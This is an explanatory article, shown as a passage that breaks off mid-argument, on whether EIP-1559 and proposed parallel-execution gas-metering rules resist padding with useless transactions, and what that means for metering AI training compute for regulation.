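# Can blockchain fee designs such as EIP-1559 resist padding when used to meter shared AI compute for governance?

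## What is being compared, and what is padding?

A blockchain is a shared ledger, with matching copies kept on many computers. On some blockchains, including Ethereum, these computers also run programs. The system measures how much computation each user's request needs and charges a fee for it. Since 2021, Ethereum has priced that computation under a rule called EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559), which uses a formula to raise or lower the price based on recent use. Developers of artificial intelligence also pay for computation by the measured amount, often by renting chips in someone else's data centre, and governments have begun to ask how much these developers use.

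Under some proposed blockchain fee designs, a user can lower their bill by requesting extra work that is useless. A regulator who used such a design to meter AI computation might face the same problem. Published theory, with definitions and proofs, covers the blockchain case, but what would happen on AI hardware is mostly inferred from that theory.

### Units and price

Any usage fee depends on the number of units attributed to a job and the price of each unit. Acilan, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Transaction Fee Market Design for Parallel Execution*, write the fee as *g* × *p*, where *g* is the number of units a transaction (a user's request to the blockchain) consumes and *p* is the price per unit. Ethereum's unit is gas, which measures the computation a transaction uses. In an example from Roughgarden (2020), *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*,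 the simplest transfer of money takes 21,000 gas. At a price of 100 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), the transfer costs 0.0021 ether, or 1.26 US dollars when an ether trades at 600 dollars.

EIP-1559 sets the price per unit of usage, and a separate rule measures the usage. A designer can keep the EIP-1559 formula and change the metering rule, as Acilan and colleagues propose for blockchains that run many transactions at once. A claim that EIP-1559 resists manipulation is therefore incomplete unless it also names the metering rule that supplies its usage figures.

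A cloud bill has the same structure. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for ten hours owes 10,000 chip-hours times the hourly rate. Useless work could in principle change either the number of units the meter assigns to a job or the price per unit. A regulator who only wants to know how much computation a developer used needs the number of units and can ignore the price.

### The parties

On a blockchain, a user submits a transaction and offers to pay for it. A block producer (a miner in older texts, a validator or block builder on Ethereum today) selects and orders waiting transactions to form a block, the next batch added to the ledger. Verifying nodes, the other computers on the network, then run the same transactions again. This repetition takes a lot of compute, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, gives as the reason heavy machine learning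 on a blockchain is impractical. Each node that repeats the work also makes its own gas count, so a gas reading never depends on one party's report.

The AI side has a customer, typically a company developing a model, and a compute provider, which owns the data centre and schedules the work. The chip maker matters too, because the finest-grained readings come from counters inside the chips, and reading them may require the maker's software. The regulator wants the resulting figure but runs none of these systems. The roles can overlap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that some AI firms manage their own data centres, which makes them both customer and provider.

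AI has no permanent equivalent of a blockchain's verifying nodes. Repeating a training run to check it would double the cost, and Heim and colleagues estimate that the workloads that interest regulators cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Padding

Padding is computation added only to change a fee, a meter reading or a reward. It can be pointless instructions inside a job or a separate throwaway job run alongside it.

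User padding is padding that a customer adds to lower their own total bill or the usage attributed to a job. Similarly, an online shopper with 48 pounds of goods and a 5-pound delivery charge that is waived at 50 pounds can add a 3-pound pair of socks, even if they don't need them, and pay 51 pounds instead of 53.

Operator padding is padding by whoever runs or schedules the system, to raise what others pay. A familiar example is an auctioneer who plants a friend, called a shill, to bid against the real buyers. The blockchain literature has adopted the word, and *Perils of Parallelism* (Wadhwa, Yaish and colleagues, 2026) calls the two practices "user shill attacks" and "scheduler shill attacks".

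In the paper's running example, a user named Alice wants to swap one digital asset for another. Her transaction touches a popular piece of data, and other transactions that need the same data have to wait while it runs. A fee rule that accounts for such delays therefore charges her a lot. Alice then adds a cheap second transaction that touches idle data and achieves nothing. Under certain rules, the block now appears to contain more work that can run in parallel, the cost spreads over more transactions, and Alice pays less for her real transaction.

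The saving has to exceed what the throwaway transaction costs, and Wadhwa and colleagues make this exact. Write *T* for the set of transactions in the block, *x* for Alice's real one and *F* for the fakes she adds. Let *g*(*x*; *T*) stand for the gas charged to *x* when the block contains *T*. User padding pays when

*g*(*x*; *T*) > *g*(*x*; *T* + *F*) + *g*(*F*; *T* + *F*).

On the left is Alice's charge without padding. On the right is her charge with it, fakes included. For the operator the condition is

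*g*(*T*; *T*) < *g*(*T*; *T* + *F*),

which says that the honest transactions together pay for more gas once the fakes are in the block. The cost of the fakes is missing from this condition because an operator who collects the fees pays that cost to itself. If the system burns part of every fee, meaning that it destroys the money so that the block producer never receives it, the operator's fakes stop being free.

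Much junk traffic is not padding. Roughgarden describes an attack on EIP-1559 in which someone overwhelms the network with a long sequence of maximum-size blocks. The attacker pays a high price for every unit and the bill only grows, so any benefit has to come from the disruption. A developer who divides a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole is not padding either, because all of the computation is real work. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of evasion to "structuring" in banking, where a criminal breaks a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report.

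### Additive and share-based meters

Whether padding can succeed depends first on how the meter assigns units.

An additive meter charges each job for its own measured use, regardless of what else is running. A household electricity meter is additive because its reading doesn't change when the neighbours switch on their oven.

A share-based meter splits a total, such as the time a batch took, among the jobs in the batch, so each job's reading depends on the other jobs. A diner's share of a split restaurant bill depends in the same way on what the rest of the table ordered.

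Suppose two one-hour jobs use different data, and a machine can run both at once. An additive meter reads one hour for each, or two in total. The makespan, the time from the start of the first job in a batch to the end of the last, is only one hour, so a share-based meter that divides it equally reads half an hour for each. Acilan and colleagues use this case as the core of their proof that no meter can both measure every job in isolation and produce readings that always add up to the makespan.

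A good reason to give up isolation is that machines do less work when jobs overlap. *Block-level fee markets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives an example. Ethereum charges 2,100 gas the first time a transaction reads a stored item, but only 100 for a repeat read within the same transaction, because the item is already in fast memory. If two users' transactions in one block each read the same item, the current additive meter charges 2,100 twice, although the computer typically still has the item in fast memory the second time. A share-based meter would charge for one slow read and one fast read, 2,200 gas in total, and split the charge equally, so each transaction would be charged 1,100.

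A share-based meter does not automatically reward padding. If the forum's equal split were extended to a third read, sent by one of the two users only as padding, the total would rise to 2,300 gas, or about 767 per read. The user who padded would owe about 1,533 gas for two reads, up from 1,100 for one, and the other user would owe less than before. Alice's trick works only under a splitting rule that reduces the charge for her real transaction by more than it charges for the fake one.

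### Why governments want a reading

The basic reason to measure AI compute is that it gives some indication of what a model can do. Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computation. For inference, the running of a finished model, the amount of computation tracks how many copies are running and how fast. Both relationships are approximate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, notes that an ability that takes 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual count of computation in AI) to train into one system may take only a hundredth of that in another that does more computation each time it runs. The paper also says that existing compute thresholds, the amounts above which a legal duty applies, count only training compute.

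Regulators can ask developers for the figure, and often do, but Heim and colleagues doubt that such reports will always be reliable, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. A provider's records look better, partly because the provider is often a separate company. It also already logs which machines a customer had and for how long, for invoicing, and these records reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. The provider can estimate computation by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours and by an assumed rate of use. This estimate is an upper limit on what the customer could have computed and doesn't record any particular training run. When the developer owns the data centre, the records also no longer come from a separate company.

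Charging for compute is separate from measuring it, and no deployed governance scheme appears to price AI compute with an EIP-1559-style fee. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists levies on data-centre electricity, cloud computing and tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), among many others. None of its 34 headings names a charge on computation whose rate a formula resets from recent use. The nearest thing in force may be a tax that Virginia lawmakers approved, which applies to data centres' electricity use rather than their computation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as apparently the first in the United States to tax that electricity use directly.

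Proposals come closer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported on a plan for an excise tax on tokens. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing tokens, concedes that a tax per FLOP might be easier to audit. But it objects that a company could halve its FLOP tax by making its model more efficient while displacing just as much human work. A more basic mistake is to choose a unit that doesn't measure computation. Leahey (2026) highlights a description of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly that puts a price on "computational processing" but defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. The work a computer does on 10 kilobytes can vary enormously.

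### The question, and a short answer

The question is whether useless work can lower a bill or a reported total. On a blockchain the bill is what matters, so the fakes have to pay for themselves. A developer trying to keep one training run below a compute threshold may not mind a larger bill. Such a developer needs only

*g*(*x*; *T*) > *g*(*x*; *T* + *F*),

which is the earlier condition without the cost of the fakes, and is therefore easier to meet. The forum example meets it. The pointless third read raised the user's combined charge from 1,100 to about 1,533 gas, yet it cut the reading on the real transaction from 1,100 to about 767. If that split is any guide to AI hardware, a meter on which padding never saves money could still understate the size of a particular job. A regulator who added up everything the customer ran would see the larger figure.

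Whether a fee design resists padding depends on the metering rule and on who vouches for the reading. Under an additive meter, useless work adds its own units and leaves those of other jobs unchanged, so it cannot lower the bill or the total. Under a share-based meter it sometimes can, depending on how the rule divides the total. Neither kind of meter protects against a false log entry. On a blockchain, the verifying nodes would catch one when they repeated the work. A regulator reading an AI compute meter would have to rely on attestation, a statement by a person, company or device that the reading is true, and that statement may come from the company whose training run is in question.

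## How does EIP-1559 set fees, and can useless transactions lower them?

Useless work can't lower a bill under EIP-1559. Ethereum's meter is additive, so extra work doesn't reduce the number of units charged, and under the formula extra usage never lowers the next price per unit and usually raises it slightly. Block producers may be able to push the price down at a profit, but they would do it by leaving blocks empty.

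### How the formula sets the price

Every block has a gas limit, which caps the total gas its transactions can use, and a gas target, which is half the limit. Ethereum's limit rose from 45 million to 60 million on 25 November 2025, as The Block reported in *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. The limit was still 60 million in February 2026, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), which makes the target 30 million.

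After each block, the protocol works out the base fee, the price per unit of gas that every transaction in the next block must pay:

*b*′ = *b* × (1 + 1/8 × (*used* − *target*) / *target*).

Here *b* is the current base fee, *b*′ is the next one, and *used* is the gas that the current block consumed. Suppose the base fee is 20 gwei. A full block uses 60 million gas, twice the target, so the fraction is 1 and the base fee rises by an eighth, to 22.5 gwei. If the block is empty, the fraction is −1 and the base fee falls by an eighth, to 17.5 gwei. If the block uses exactly the target amount, the base fee stays at 20 gwei.

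EIP-1559 sets the block size limit above the target so that high demand can show up as bigger blocks. As Roughgarden points out, a blockchain records only the transactions that got in, not those that the price kept out. If every block were full, nobody could tell from the ledger whether the price was right or far too low.

Each user sets a tip for the block producer and a fee cap, which is the most they will pay per unit in total. They pay the base fee plus the tip, or the cap if that is lower. With a base fee of 20 gwei, a tip of 1 and a cap of 30, a user pays 21 gwei per unit. The protocol burns 20 of this and the producer gets 1. With a cap of 20.5, the producer would get only 0.5. If the base fee rises above the cap, the transaction has to wait. For example, four full blocks in a row raise the base fee from 20 to about 32 gwei, which is too high for a transaction capped at 30.

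*The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) says that many other blockchains, including Arbitrum, Base, Optimism and Avalanche, use variants of the mechanism. It describes Ethereum's formula as a straight-line approximation to an exponential one. After a full block, the exponential formula would raise a 20 gwei fee to 22.66 gwei, while Ethereum's raises it to 22.5.

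Ethereum is about to change the gas count that goes into the fee. An upgrade called Glamsterdam, which was still on test networks in early December 2026, changes how much gas some operations use, particularly those that add to the data the network stores. Core developers have agreed on a gas limit of at least 200 million after the upgrade (Beiko, 2026, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*). They had planned to try that limit on a test network called Hoodi in October, but postponed the run to investigate the new storage charges (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*). Testers had found a few existing programs that the new charges could make vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has since rescheduled the run for 15 December, with no changes to the upgrade.

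### What a useless transaction does to the bill

Suppose Alice makes a swap that uses 200,000 gas when the base fee is 20 gwei. Before any tip, the swap costs her 4 million gwei, or 0.004 ether. She then adds a pointless transfer to herself in the same block, which uses 21,000 gas. The swap's cost doesn't change, because it still uses 200,000 gas and earlier blocks have already determined this block's base fee. The transfer adds 0.00042 ether to her bill, an increase of 10.5%.

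Padding cannot save money, whichever fake transactions are chosen, because the gas charged for the swap is the same with or without them and each fake uses additional gas.

The transfer can also affect the next block's base fee. If the current block would otherwise have hit its target exactly, it now uses 30,021,000 gas, and the next base fee is 20.00175 gwei instead of 20. This is a tiny increase, but Alice wants the fee to fall. If the block was already full, her transfer replaces someone else's transaction, and the next base fee is the same as it would have been without her transfer.

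Filling a block with junk transactions raises the base fee, even though a full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee slightly below where it started. From 20, the full block raises the fee to 22.5, and the empty block lowers it to about 19.7, because an eighth of 22.5 is more than an eighth of 20. The empty block causes the entire decrease. If the first block had stayed on target, the same empty block would have lowered the base fee to 17.5.

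Berger and colleagues prove a more general result for the exponential version. Except in extreme cases, the cheapest way to use a fixed total of gas over a fixed number of blocks is to use nothing until the price falls to its minimum, then hold usage at the target for as long as possible, and finally use the rest in a burst at the limit. The burst comes last so that the price increases it causes apply to as little gas as possible. The plan never calls for extra usage early on, because the price depends on a running backlog of usage above the target, and an extra unit of gas either adds to that backlog or leaves it unchanged.

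### Can the block producer gain from fakes?

Operator padding needs a separate argument because the block producer chooses what goes into each block and collects part of the fees. Roughgarden set three tests for a fee mechanism in 2020 and restated them in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021), shortly after Ethereum adopted EIP-1559.

One test of a fee design is whether a block producer who cares only about profit from the current block does best by including the transactions the protocol intends and adding no fakes. The version of a second-price auction that a blockchain can run fails this test. Say a block has room for three transactions of equal size, everyone pays the lowest winning bid, and the top bids are 10, 8 and 3. An honest producer earns three times 3, or 9. If the producer replaces the bid of 3 with a fake bid of 8, the two remaining users pay 8 each and the producer earns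 16.

Under EIP-1559 this trick loses money. Let *r* be the base fee, *μ* the producer's own cost of handling a unit of gas, *b*ₜ the price per unit that transaction *t* pays, and *g*ₜ its gas. Roughgarden writes the producer's profit as

Σ(real) (*b*ₜ − *r* − *μ*) *g*ₜ − Σ(fake) (*r* + *μ*) *g*ₜ.

Fake transactions appear only in the second sum. They can't raise what real users pay, because no user's payment depends on the other transactions in the block. Each unit of fake gas costs the producer *r* + *μ*. At a base fee of 20 gwei, even the smallest fake transfer burns 0.00042 ether.

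The test for users is whether they have an obvious best bid, one that doesn't require guessing what others will offer. Under EIP-1559, their best bid is normally to set the fee cap to what the transaction is worth to them and the tip to just cover the producer's cost. This fails when the base fee is "excessively low", meaning that the users willing to pay *r* + *μ* (the base fee plus the producer's cost) want more gas than a full block can hold. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand suddenly more than doubles, and the base fee remains excessively low for five periods as it climbs from 33 to 60 gwei. Until it catches up, users have to outbid each other with tips.

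The last test covers off-chain agreements, which are private deals between users and a block producer to settle part of the payment outside the ledger. A mechanism passes if no such deal leaves the group better off than open bidding could. EIP-1559 always passes because the protocol burns *r* on every unit of gas in the block regardless of any deal, so moving payments off the ledger saves the group nothing.

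A producer can still have a way to charge more under a mechanism that passes these tests. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, describe a producer who publicly threatens to exclude anyone who doesn't pay an extra 5 dollars. The producer gains if even one user gives in. EIP-1559 fails their test for such threats, and they report an earlier proof that no mechanism can pass it along with the other three. The threat raises what users pay, as operator padding does, but involves no useless computation.

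### Why the burn matters

If the producer kept the base fee, a fake transaction would cost it only *μ* per unit, because it would get the rest of its payment back. Roughgarden shows how producers could then use padding to keep the price up.

A demand curve from another of his examples can illustrate his general argument. Users want 20,000,000 − 150,000*p* gas per block at a price of *p* gwei, and the target is 12.5 million gas. At 50 gwei, users want exactly the target amount, and producers who keep the base fee collect 0.625 ether per block. At 66⅔ gwei, users want only 10 million gas, but the producers collect about 0.667 ether. Normally the higher price wouldn't last, because blocks would fall short of the target and the formula would lower the base fee. But the producers can add 2.5 million gas of fake transactions to every block, which keeps usage on target and the price at 66⅔ gwei.

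This scheme would be hard to detect because outsiders can't easily tell the fakes from real transactions. It would also be hard to break up because no producer gains by leaving, since each already does best by including every user who will pay the going price. With the burn, the same fakes would destroy about 0.167 ether per block, and the producers wouldn't receive the base fee they were trying to raise.

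If producers kept the base fee, they could also undercut it by privately refunding part of it. Suppose the base fee is 20 gwei per unit of gas and a user's transaction is worth only 12 to them. The user pays 20 on the ledger and the producer returns 9. Both gain if handling the transaction costs the producer less than 11. The base fee then no longer keeps anyone out, and the system reverts to an auction in which users pay what they bid. Burning only half of the base fee would be a weak compromise, because Roughgarden expects the official fee to settle at twice its normal level, with producers and users dividing the unburned half.

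The base fee has to be kept from the producer of the block it was paid in, but it doesn't have to be destroyed. Roughgarden suggests paying it to the producers of later blocks instead.

### Lowering the base fee by leaving blocks empty

A producer can lower the base fee by publishing empty blocks, which is the opposite of padding. Ten in a row would take it from 20 gwei to about 5.3. In Roughgarden's analysis, a producer or perfectly coordinated cartel with more than half of the network's block-making power could publish empty blocks until the base fee reached its minimum, then keep blocks at or below the target to hold it there. It could then collect as tips money that the protocol would have burned.

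He thought such a cartel would be fragile, because each member earns more by filling its own block with paying transactions while the others leave theirs empty. Empty blocks are also easy to spot, and filling them with fake transactions would burn money and push the base fee back up.

That argument assumes that producers without a cartel consider only the current block. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and finds that a single producer with well under half of the power could profit. When its turn comes after someone else's block, the producer publishes an empty block, which lowers the base fee but forfeits the tips. If it also gets the next turn, it publishes target-size blocks at the reduced base fee until its run of turns ends.

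In a case that they plot, the usual tip is 1/25 of the base fee. With a base fee of 20 gwei, that is a tip of 0.8, and users pay 20.8 in total. The empty block cuts the base fee to 17.5. Azouvi and colleagues assume that users then raise their tips so that they still pay nearly as much as before, in this case 20.4. The producer now receives 2.9 gwei per unit instead of 0.8. The strategy pays on average if the producer's share of turns, *pₓ*, satisfies

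*pₓ* > *ε* / (*φb** + (1 − *α*)*ε*),

where *ε* is the usual tip, *b** the usual base fee, *φ* the adjustment rate of 1/8, and *α* the part of the tip that users keep for themselves, here one half. The numbers give 0.8/2.9, or about 28%. The paper notes that some groups of Ethereum producers held more than 20% at the time.

Two further findings make the attack look easier. First, Ethereum's producers knew their turns at least 32 blocks ahead, so a producer could wait until it was certain of two in a row. On the numbers above, it would then earn 2.9 gwei per unit over the two blocks instead of 1.6, whatever its overall share of turns. Second, other producers may join the attack rather than undo it. If the tip were the same size and bigger blocks would bring in only a fifth more in tips, a producer with about 22% of the turns could gain by keeping its own blocks at target size after the attacker's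 empty one.

A user can also start the attack, by bribing a producer to leave a block empty and then sending their transactions in the next one. This is probably the closest EIP-1559 comes to letting someone pay to lower their own bill. The bribe has to cover the producer's lost tips, which are 0.024 ether for a target-size block of 30 million gas, and the user saves 2.5 gwei per unit of gas. The saving therefore exceeds the bribe only if the user's real transactions use more than 9.6 million gas, nearly a third of a target-size block.

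The result depends on how users respond. If they kept offering a tip of 0.8 after the base fee fell, the producer would have given up a block's tips for little or no gain. The bribery version, by contrast, requires other users to be slow to raise their tips. The analysis also assumes steady demand, which Azouvi and colleagues consider cautious because a producer who could build up a queue of waiting transactions might earn more. Their evidence comes from a model and simulations, not from attacks observed on Ethereum.

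They also proposed a fix, which Goren (2023) formally proposed as a change to Ethereum in *EIP-7378*. The formula would use a weighted average of past block sizes, with the most recent counting most. If each block counts half as much as the one after it, an empty block lowers the base fee from 20 to 18.75 instead of 17.5, and a full block then raises it to about 19.3. Even supporters of the change did not consider the risk to the network severe at the time, and the proposal is now marked "Stagnant".

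### Spam on low-fee networks

Useless transactions are nonetheless common where gas is cheap. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, studied them on Base and Arbitrum, two networks that process transactions cheaply and post records of them to Ethereum. Trading bots there send many transactions that check whether a profitable trade exists and, if not, do nothing. The paper cites earlier measurements in which this spam used over half of all gas on Base in early 2025, with only 6 to 12% of attempts ending in a trade.

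This is not padding, because the profit that a bot hopes for comes from the trade and not from a lower bill.

In the model, bots keep joining until the average attempt makes no profit. Suppose the trades available in a block are worth 100 dollars and *S* attempts land at random positions in it. Each attempt earns 100/(*S* + 1) dollars on average, because a trade that appears after the last attempt goes unclaimed. Spam therefore settles at 19 attempts if each costs 5 dollars, and at 9 if each costs 10 dollars.

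Larger blocks bring more spam because they make gas cheaper. After an Ethereum upgrade cut its costs in March 2024, the Base network raised its gas target in steps. By June 2025, the gas used by spam had grown 184-fold and other gas use 11-fold. Across 912 days of data, a 1% higher gas target was associated with 1.64% more spam gas. When Base cut the target from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025, spam fell by 34% over the next month and other use fell by 24%.

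Base then introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it four times. Wang and colleagues compared average daily gas before and after each step:

| Date | New minimum (gwei) | Spam gas | Other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December 2025 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 23 January 2026 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 3 February 2026 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
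| 20 February 2026 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

Spam's share of gas fell from 27% to around 10% over the whole period, and stayed mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. But spam rose after two of the five steps, possibly because volatile markets offered more trades to chase, and there was no comparison network to separate the effect of the steps from that of the markets. The evidence from Arbitrum is weaker still. Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee to 0.02 gwei in January 2026, and spam fell by 23% over the next 90 days. Other use also fell, by 16%, so spam's share only dropped from 21.5% to 20%. A burst from three short-lived bot programs, which made up 45% of Arbitrum's spam in February, hid part of the decline.

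A minimum price deters spam because it raises the cost of each attempt without raising the reward. It would not deter users from padding under a fee that depends on parallel execution, because the cost of the fake transactions and the saving they produce are both amounts of gas, and a higher price per unit multiplies them equally.

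## Which fee designs can be padded, and what fixes them?

A user or an operator can profit from padding when the gas charged for one transaction depends on the other transactions in the block. Designers propose these rules because some transactions hold up others on a blockchain that runs many at once. The most promising fix sets a separate price for each piece of data before the block begins, so nothing added to the block can change the charges within it. An operator may still gain by raising the next block's prices, and the published estimates of what it takes to prevent this need correcting.

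### Why charge for contention?

Ethereum runs transactions one after another, so a transaction's running time is a fair measure of how long it makes others wait. Solana, Aptos and Sui run transactions on several processor cores at once. Two transactions can run side by side only if neither changes data that the other uses. If both need to update the same trading pool, one has to wait. This competition for data is called contention.

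When transactions run in parallel, a fee based only on running time leaves out much of the burden a transaction puts on others. Acilan and colleagues give the example of a transaction that runs for six units of time and locks six pieces of data throughout, although it works on each for only one unit. Any other transaction that needs one of the six has to wait. Ethereum's current rule would charge it no more than a six-unit transaction that uses one piece of data that no other transaction needs. The rule therefore gives users no reason to write transactions that are easy to run in parallel.

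Acilan and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum's workload could run about five times faster if the computers knew in advance which data each transaction would use. They also cite a finding that fewer than 2% of Ethereum transactions disclose this. Sui and Solana already charge more for congested data, but through auctions in which users pay what they bid and have to guess what others will offer.

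Ethereum is moving towards parallel execution too. Its Glamsterdam upgrade includes block-level access lists, which record the data a block's transactions touched so that other computers can check independent transactions in parallel. Smith (2026), in *Ethereum’s BALs Turn Block Contention Into the Scaling Test*, expects the lists to expose contention in trading pools and lending markets. Developers have not set a date for the main-network upgrade, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). EIP-1559 does not charge for contention, but Wadhwa and colleagues argue that a blockchain has to price it once transactions run in parallel.

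### Four ways to count gas

In Acilan and colleagues' model, each transaction *x* has a running time *t*(*x*) and a list of data items that it locks while it runs. The makespan of a set of transactions *T* is *v*(*T*).

The current rule charges a transaction for its own running time:

*g*(*x*) = *t*(*x*).

The weighted area rule also charges for the data that the transaction locks:

*g*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) × (1 + Σ *wᵣ*),

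where the sum runs over the items on the transaction's list and *wᵣ* is the weight of item *r*. Items in greater demand can have higher weights, but the weights must not depend on the block under construction. If every weight is 1, the transaction that locks six items for six units of time uses 6 × 7 = 42 gas, and one that locks a single item for as long uses 12.

Time-proportional makespan divides the makespan of the whole block in proportion to running time:

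*g*(*x*; *T*) = *v*(*T*) × *t*(*x*) / (total running time of all transactions in *T*).

Suppose a one-hour and a three-hour transaction run side by side. The makespan, the time until both finish, is three hours. The short transaction is charged for 0.75 of those hours and the long one for 2.25.

The Shapley rule uses a method from game theory to divide the makespan among the block's transactions. If the transactions are added one at a time, a transaction's gas is the amount it lengthens the makespan when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the same example, the short transaction adds one hour if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so its gas is 0.5. The long one adds three hours if it goes first and two if it goes second, so its gas is 2.5.

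Three of the properties that Acilan and colleagues examine matter most for padding. A rule satisfies set inclusion if adding transactions to a group never lowers the group's total gas. It satisfies efficiency if the gas readings in a block always add up to the makespan. It satisfies easy estimation if a transaction's gas doesn't depend on the rest of the block, so a user can calculate it before sending the transaction.

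| Metering rule | Set inclusion | Efficiency | Easy estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted area | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time-proportional makespan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shapley | No | Yes | No |

No rule can have both efficiency and easy estimation, as the earlier example of two one-hour jobs showed.

Set inclusion rules out user padding as long as all gas has the same price, because adding fake transactions to a user's real one cannot lower the user's total gas. Time-proportional makespan has this property because a fake increases the user's share without shortening the makespan. For example, a user whose transactions take 2 of a block's 10 hours pays for 2/10 of the makespan. After adding a one-hour fake, the user pays for 3/11, a larger share of a makespan that is at least as long.

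That argument assumes that adding a transaction never shortens the makespan. This holds if the scheduler always finds the best schedule, but Acilan and colleagues note that doing so takes too much computation and that real systems usually rely on rules of thumb. With a crude scheduler, the assumption can fail. Suppose there are four one-hour transactions. A needs data item 1, B needs items 1 and 2, C needs items 2 and 3, and D needs items 3 and 4. The scheduler goes down the list in the order A, D, B, C and starts whatever it can. It runs A and D together, then B, then C, which takes three hours, and charges each transaction 0.75.

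D's owner now adds to the top of the list a fake six-minute transaction that locks item 4. D can't start immediately, so the scheduler runs C beside A, then B and D together, and finishes in two hours. D's owner pays about 0.54 for D and the fake together, a saving of 28%. The fake happens to improve the schedule, so the other users also pay less. But a designer who relies on set inclusion has to check the scheduler as well as the formula.

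Adding useless instructions to a transaction doesn't help a padder under any of the four rules. Acilan and colleagues show that a longer running time or a longer list of data never lowers a transaction's gas, as long as the scheduler behaves reasonably. A padder therefore has to submit separate fake transactions.

### Two attacks, with numbers

Wadhwa and colleagues show how user padding can work under the Shapley rule. In their example, a user's real transaction takes three units of time and needs a popular data item. Two one-unit transactions need the same item, and a two-unit transaction uses a different one. The three transactions that share an item must run one at a time, so the makespan is 5. The user's charge is 8/3 gas, or about 2.667.

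The user then adds a fake one-unit transaction that touches only the less popular item. It runs in parallel with the transactions queued for the popular item, so the makespan stays at 5. The charge for the real transaction drops to 137/60 (about 2.283), and the charge for the fake one is 11/30 (about 0.367). The total is 53/20 (2.65), which saves the user 1/60 of a unit of gas, or about 0.6%.

It arises because the rule averages over all orders. In some of them, the fake joins before the real transaction and lengthens the makespan, so the real one adds less. For example, if both transactions on the less popular item come first, they take three units, and the real transaction can run beside them without adding anything.

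The saving in this example is fragile. If the fake took two units instead of one, the user's total would rise to about 2.73. The user also needs to know much of what else will be in the block while other people are still filling it. Blockchains may never adopt the rule, since Acilan and colleagues expect Shapley charges to be impractical to compute for large blocks.

Larger savings are possible, however. Acilan and colleagues use an example to prove that the Shapley rule lacks set inclusion, and the same example works as an attack. A user has two one-unit transactions that need the same data item, and somebody else has a one-unit transaction on another item. The user pays 5/3 and the other person pays 1/3. If the user adds a fake one-unit transaction on the other person's item, the user's total payment falls to 3/2, a saving of 10%. The makespan is still 2, so the other person's payment rises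 to 1/2.

Under time-proportional makespan, an operator can raise honest users' fees by adding fake transactions. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, two honest transactions take six units each and use different items, so they can run at the same time. The makespan is 6, and each is charged 3. The operator then adds a six-unit fake transaction that locks both items, so it must run alone. The makespan becomes 12, each of the three transactions is charged 4, and the honest users' total rises from 6 to 8.

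The fake transaction is free for an operator who keeps all the fees. Burning a third of each fee would remove the profit, because the operator would lose 4/3 on the fake transaction and gain the same amount from honest users. Even without the burn, the fake transaction doubles the time the block takes, so the operator gains only if no fee-paying transactions were waiting to use that time.

Both attacks are worked examples against proposed rules. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test them on a live network.

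### How fakes become cheaper

The calculations so far used the same price for every unit of gas, but users choose their own tips, so they can pay a high price for the real transaction and a low one for the fake. Suppose the user in the Shapley example pays five times the base fee for the real transaction, to get it in quickly, and only the base fee for the fake. Adding the fake then cuts the bill from 13.33 to 11.78 times the base fee, a saving of nearly 12% instead of 0.6%.

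Low-priced fakes also defeat the protection that set inclusion gives to time-proportional makespan. If two one-unit transactions run in parallel, each is charged half a unit. If the owner of one adds a one-unit fake that runs in parallel with both, each of the three is charged a third of a unit. At the same prices as before, the owner's total bill falls by 20%, from 2.5 to 2.

Fake transactions that barely execute cost even less. Wadhwa and colleagues call a transaction contingent if the data it uses depends on what it reads when it runs. Alice's swap, for example, reads a price and goes ahead only if the price is good. She has to declare the price, the trading pool and her own balance, but if the price is bad, her transaction uses only the price.

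Suppose the items cost 1, 3 and 1. A successful swap costs 5. If the swap stops after reading the price, Alice has used only 1 unit's worth, but the system reserved the other 4 for her and may have kept other transactions waiting. Someone has to bear that cost. Wadhwa and colleagues write *α* for the fraction that the user pays, so Alice owes

1 + 4*α*.

She pays only for what she used if *α* is 0, and for everything she declared if *α* is 1. They describe the design proposed for Monad, another parallel blockchain, as having an *α* of 1. They also prove that predicting which items a transaction will use is, in general, essentially as hard as running it, so the operator can't avoid the problem that way.

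A padder can therefore declare a large fake on idle data and have it stop almost immediately. The meter treats the declared work as real when it divides the makespan, but the padder owes only a fraction *α* of the fake's full charge. If the fake's brief run costs nothing, the saving in the Shapley example rises from 0.6% when *α* is 1 to 7.5% when *α* is one half and 14% when *α* is 0.

### What no metering rule can do

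A rule whose readings always add up to the makespan cannot resist operator padding if the number of cores is limited. For example, consider three identical one-hour transactions that use different data and run on two cores. Any two can run together and finish in one hour, but all three take two hours because the third has to wait for a free core.

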